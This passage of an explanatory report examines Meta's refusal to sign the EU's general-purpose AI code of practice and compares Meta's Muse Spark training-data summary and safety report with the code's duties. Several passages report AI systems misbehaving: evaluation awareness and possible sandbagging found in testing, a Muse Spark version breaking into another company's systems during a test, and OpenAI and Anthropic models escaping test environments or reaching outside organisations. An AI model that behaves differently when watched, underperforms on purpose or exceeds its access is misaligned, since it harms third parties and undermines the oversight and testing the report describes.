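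Carey's criticism supports Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty but not his decision not to sign. If the uncertainty comes from the Act, Meta faces it whether or not it signs. The code removes some of that uncertainty by naming four risks that every signatory must examine, although companies still have to look for others.

### Open-weight models

At the time, Meta published the parameters, or "weights", of its Llama models, which may have made it harder for Meta to comply with the code. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer or switch the model off, but it cannot do this with copies on other people's computers.

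Several measures in the safety chapter are awkward for open-weight models. A signatory can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, even if it later finds the risks unacceptable, so it would have to be confident before release that the risks would stay acceptable. Safeguards also have to withstand attempts to remove them by further training, which someone who has the weights can do much more easily. One of the chapter's suggested safeguards is to keep the weights private at first.

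The security commitment ends once a model's weights are public, and other parts of the chapter also accommodate open models. Companies can monitor a model after release through software repositories, public forums and known malware, so they don't need access to users' conversations. They can also give outside evaluators access by making the weights available for download.

Refusing to sign doesn't solve the main problem, because Article 55 also requires companies to mitigate risks from the "use" of their models and has no exemption for open ones. Outside the code, Meta has more room to argue about what mitigation can mean once a model is public, but it can't argue that the duty doesn't apply.

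Open release is a plausible motive for Meta's refusal, but this is an inference. Kaplan cited uncertainty and scope, and did not tie either to open models. According to Bruegel, softer copyright enforcement and vague wording made the code acceptable to most large developers. Bruegel presents no evidence about Meta's reasoning, so its explanation does not show that copyright kept Meta from signing.

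### The opposite complaint

Many critics thought the code required too little. Five members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, accused the Commission of allowing last-minute changes that removed public transparency measures and weakened risk assessment. In a letter that Axel Voss posted on LinkedIn, they objected that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted. According to Andrews, the group also thought that the code created legal uncertainty, but because it narrowed the Act, not because it went beyond it, as Meta claimed. A company might therefore follow the code and still fall short of the law. Benifei nevertheless welcomed the provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and argued that companies had won such important concessions that they had "no excuse" not to uphold the code.

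The limits on publication are a serious weakness because researchers and journalists often can't check a company's reasoning, which leaves most of the checking to the AI Office. The chairs doubted that the office had enough staff, and supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200.

Companies can also choose generous risk thresholds, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that they must set them in advance. Carey similarly criticises the Act, which he thinks leaves private companies to decide what systemic risk means. A developer can therefore find a measure excessive because of the procedure it imposes, while a critic finds it too weak because of how much risk it may allow.

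Copyright divided people differently. COMMUNIA's *Is web scraping the only copyright concern for AI?* (2025), a post by an association that campaigns for the public domain, says the third draft toned down the copyright chapter "quite a bit" but made improvements for open-source developers. Rightsholders wanted strict technical rules, and many considered robots.txt too crude for expressing their wishes because it was not designed for that. But they had not agreed on a replacement. Marcelin and Apraxine mention a researcher's list of six other standards, none of which had won general support.

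## What has not signing meant for Meta?

As of December 2026, refusing to sign the code had done Meta little visible harm. The company released a new model in Europe and published both the training-data summary that the AI Act requires and a long safety report. When the Commission began to use its new powers, the publicly known inquiries concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed.

### Did Meta change its mind?

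On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's list of signatories had 21 companies that had signed the whole code, plus xAI, which had signed only one chapter. Meta was not on it. The first list, in August 2025, had 26 companies, so at least five names had since disappeared, with no reasons listed. Apple, Alibaba and DeepSeek were also absent, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were still on the list.

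Meta signed a separate EU code in July 2026, without changing its position on the general-purpose AI code. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content helps companies comply with Article 50 of the AI Act, whose rules took effect on 2 August. Under these rules, chatbots must tell people they are dealing with an AI, and AI-generated or altered images, video and audio must carry labels and machine-readable marks, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). More than 180 organisations had signed the transparency code by the time the rules took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

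The two codes are easy to confuse because the 2025 code also has a chapter called "Transparency". That chapter is about documenting how a company built its model, while the content-labelling code is about what users see. Meta made no commitments about training data, copyright opt-outs or safety testing when it signed the content-labelling code. Signing it also didn't contradict Kaplan, who had objected to the 2025 code, not to voluntary codes in general.

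### Muse Spark

Muse Spark, the model behind the Meta AI assistant, is the best evidence of what Meta does as a non-signatory. Meta released it on 8 April 2026, after the duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply, so the transition period doesn't cover it.

Meta published Llama's weights but has not published Muse Spark's. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, assumes a user without access to the weights. The code's awkward demands on open-weight developers were a plausible motive for the refusal in 2025, but they don't apply to this model. Meta still hadn't signed five months after releasing it. Open weights may therefore have mattered less to the decision than they seemed to, although Meta could also want to keep the option of publishing later models' weights.

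Does Muse Spark count as a model with systemic risk? Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), its training-data summary for the model, gives more than 10 trillion tokens for text, the same again for images and video, and the same for audio. Using the earlier estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and assuming that training used each token once, one can work out how large the model would have to be to reach the threshold:

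10^25 ÷ (6 × 3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.6 × 10^10 parameters

That is about 56 billion. The summary doesn't give Muse Spark's parameter count, but Meta compares the model with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and a model in that class very probably passes the threshold. If so, Article 55 applies to it in addition to Article 53.

### The training-data summary

Meta answered "No" to the question in the AI Office's template about whether it has signed the code. The provider must then describe how it respects rightsholders' opt-outs, including the opt-out protocols it follows. Meta wrote that its policy is to provide information about its crawlers on its developer site, and that it may update the site from time to time. Elsewhere in the form, it says the crawlers are designed to respect "standard web protocols", but it doesn't name robots.txt or any other protocol.

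Not signing makes a clear difference only in this part of the form. A signatory has publicly promised to follow robots.txt, so a newspaper or photographer knows what to hold it to. With Meta, they have to rely on a web page that the company can rewrite. That page may well contain the details missing from the form, but linking to it is a poor substitute for giving them in the form itself.

Other fields contain just as little detail. Meta uses the same sentence to describe its text, its images and video, its audio, and the private datasets it obtained from third parties. It names no dataset in the field for large public datasets, and it again refers readers to the developer site for the most relevant websites crawled. The European Commission had told rightsholders to expect detailed descriptions and a list of all the large public datasets.

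Meta is more forthcoming about its own users. It confirms that it trained the model on people's interactions with its AI and on data from services like Facebook and Instagram. It also confirms having licensing agreements with rightsholders. Oddly, the training data runs up to June 2026, two months after the model's release. Meta doesn't explain this, though it may have continued training the model.

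The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, evaluated the summary on 21 July 2026. It marks each part of a summary for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, which make up the transparency score. Accessibility and ease of comprehension make up the usefulness score. AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026) gives Meta 53.61% for transparency, a C, and 48.64% for usefulness, a D+. The marks vary a great deal between parts:

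| Part of the summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| User data | 86% | 100% |
| Private data sources | 73% | 100% |
| Data processing, including opt-outs | 66% | 48% |
| Crawled data | 56% | 24% |
| Public data sources | 32% | 44% |
| Synthetic and other data | 16% | 0% |

The lab deducted marks because Meta had put key information on other pages. The lab also couldn't find the first version of the summary, although Meta labels the current one "V2".

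The ranking of the parts fits what Meta wrote, but the exact percentages are less reliable. The evaluation gives full marks for consistency throughout, which is generous given the June date. It also calls the model "MAI Image 2", a Microsoft product, in one place, so somebody probably reused text from another evaluation.

Other developers' summaries are thin too. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August 2026 that many developers had published only brief information about their training data, or none. A missing summary isn't always a breach, because the transition period still covers models released before August 2025. That period does not excuse a company that has released a newer model without a summary, whether or not the company signed the code.

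### The safety report

Meta's safety report on Muse Spark is more than 150 pages long, and much of it covers the same topics as the Model Report that signatories send to the AI Office. Meta tested the model under its own Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which sets risk thresholds in advance, as the code requires signatories to do.

Meta handled the risk that Muse Spark could help make chemical or biological weapons through much the same steps a signatory would follow. It tested the model's scientific knowledge, its skill at laboratory troubleshooting and its ability to help with specific steps in making a weapon. The model did well enough that Meta could not rule out that it would substantially help an attacker, so Meta rated the unprotected model "high risk". Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added monitoring for persistent misuse. It judged the remaining risk "moderate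 or lower" and released the model.

Meta rated the model's cybersecurity risk "moderate or lower" without needing to reduce it first, partly because the model was worse at hacking than its rivals. It solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, compared with 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

The differences from the code are in the details:

| Subject | A signatory's duties under the code | Meta's published account of Muse Spark |
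|---|---|---|
| Timing | Report to the AI Office by release, or up to 15 business days later under certain conditions | Report dated 14 business days after release |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |
| Other risks always examined | Loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation | Loss of control and cybersecurity |
| Protection against theft | Withstand attackers of a specified skill and budget | Access controls and monitoring, with no level of attacker specified |
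| Publication | A summary, and only where necessary | More than 150 pages |

The most serious gap is the lack of a category for harmful manipulation. Meta did test whether the model could help with social engineering (tricking people into giving up passwords, for example) and how readily it flatters users. But it didn't treat influence over large populations as a catastrophic risk, even though it owns Facebook and Instagram.

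Meta also postponed part of its biological assessment. Its framework covers the risk that a well-resourced group uses a model to develop a new kind of biological weapon. Meta thought Muse Spark might pose similar risks in this area, but left the full assessment until a future deployment triggers it, because people could at first use the model only through Meta's own products. That may be reasonable, since a chat assistant is less useful to such a group than direct access through software. A signatory that made the same choice would have to justify it to the AI Office.

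Outside testers did take part, including Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and related behaviour. Apollo found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model it had examined before. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would otherwise. Meta followed up and found that this recognition affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. Meta also looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, and found too little evidence to conclude that the model was doing it. It acknowledged that such tests can't rule out sufficiently sophisticated sandbagging.

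Meta may have given the AI Office more than it published, so its public report doesn't settle whether Meta complies with Article 55. For outside researchers, the report is more useful than the summary a signatory has to publish. But a signatory has committed to following the code's procedure for its later models too, while Meta can change its own framework without giving the explanation the code requires.

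### What the 2026 amendment changed

The companies that campaigned for a pause got part of what they wanted. The amending law of July 2026 gives certain high-risk AI systems until December 2027 to comply, and those built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua.

Meta had wanted the whole framework paused until at least August 2028. It got that date for one group of high-risk systems, but no delay for the duties the code covers.

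### The first requests for information

The AI Office's enforcement powers began on schedule on 2 August 2026. They include ordering a company to reduce a model's risks or withdraw the model from the market. Before the powers took effect, the European Commission said in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that the AI Office had been holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025. The office would continue to prefer these dialogues and would use its formal powers where they weren't enough.

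Four days later, Meta confirmed that one of its own models had broken into another organisation's systems during a test, Fortune (2026) reported. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of Meta's models, had accidentally given the model internet access, and the model exploited a security flaw in a third party's service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters report, cites The Information's claim that the model was Muse Spark 1.1, a later version of the April model, and that it had altered the other company's internal environment.

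The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. Meta is not bound by that deadline, but Article 55 of the AI Act still requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026, MLex) reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models about protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules.

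It is unclear whether Meta received a request, because the Commission did not name the recipients. Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral had not replied when Euractiv published its report. Virkkunen said the copyright requests went to companies that had not published their training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Meta had published a form for Muse Spark, so the first ground would not apply to that model, but the second might. The September list of signatories had only 22 names, including xAI, so some of the copyright requests must have gone to companies that hadn't signed.

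Virkkunen also said the Commission had sent the safety questions to only some providers because it had already been in close contact with others. That fits the Commission's earlier warning to non-signatories, but it is not evidence that Meta got extra questions.

Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, thinks the AI Office expects a company to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If so, Meta was right to fear that the code would become the standard for everyone. But this is one lawyer's view, and the Commission has not published a decision that tests it.

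### The pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies in the most visible trouble, had both signed the whole code. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites Euronews reporting that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

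*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are technically harder to monitor. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson's reply that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

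The cases may fail for a reason unrelated to the code. The Act exempts research activities, and both companies' incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but the legal experts Stanciuc mentions doubted that the Act extends that far.

Meta described its incident as similar to those at other companies, but the reports about formal investigations name only OpenAI and Anthropic. Perhaps the Commission considers Meta's case less serious, or is dealing with it privately. It may also lack the staff to pursue every company at once. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

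OpenAI and Anthropic faced questions even though they signed, and signing may have made some of those questions easier to ask. The Commission can compare a signatory's conduct with its specific promises about testing, security and reporting. It would have to base a case against Meta on the much shorter text of Article 55.

Meta has separate disputes with the Commission under competition law and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A fine in one of those cases would not be a penalty for refusing to sign the code.
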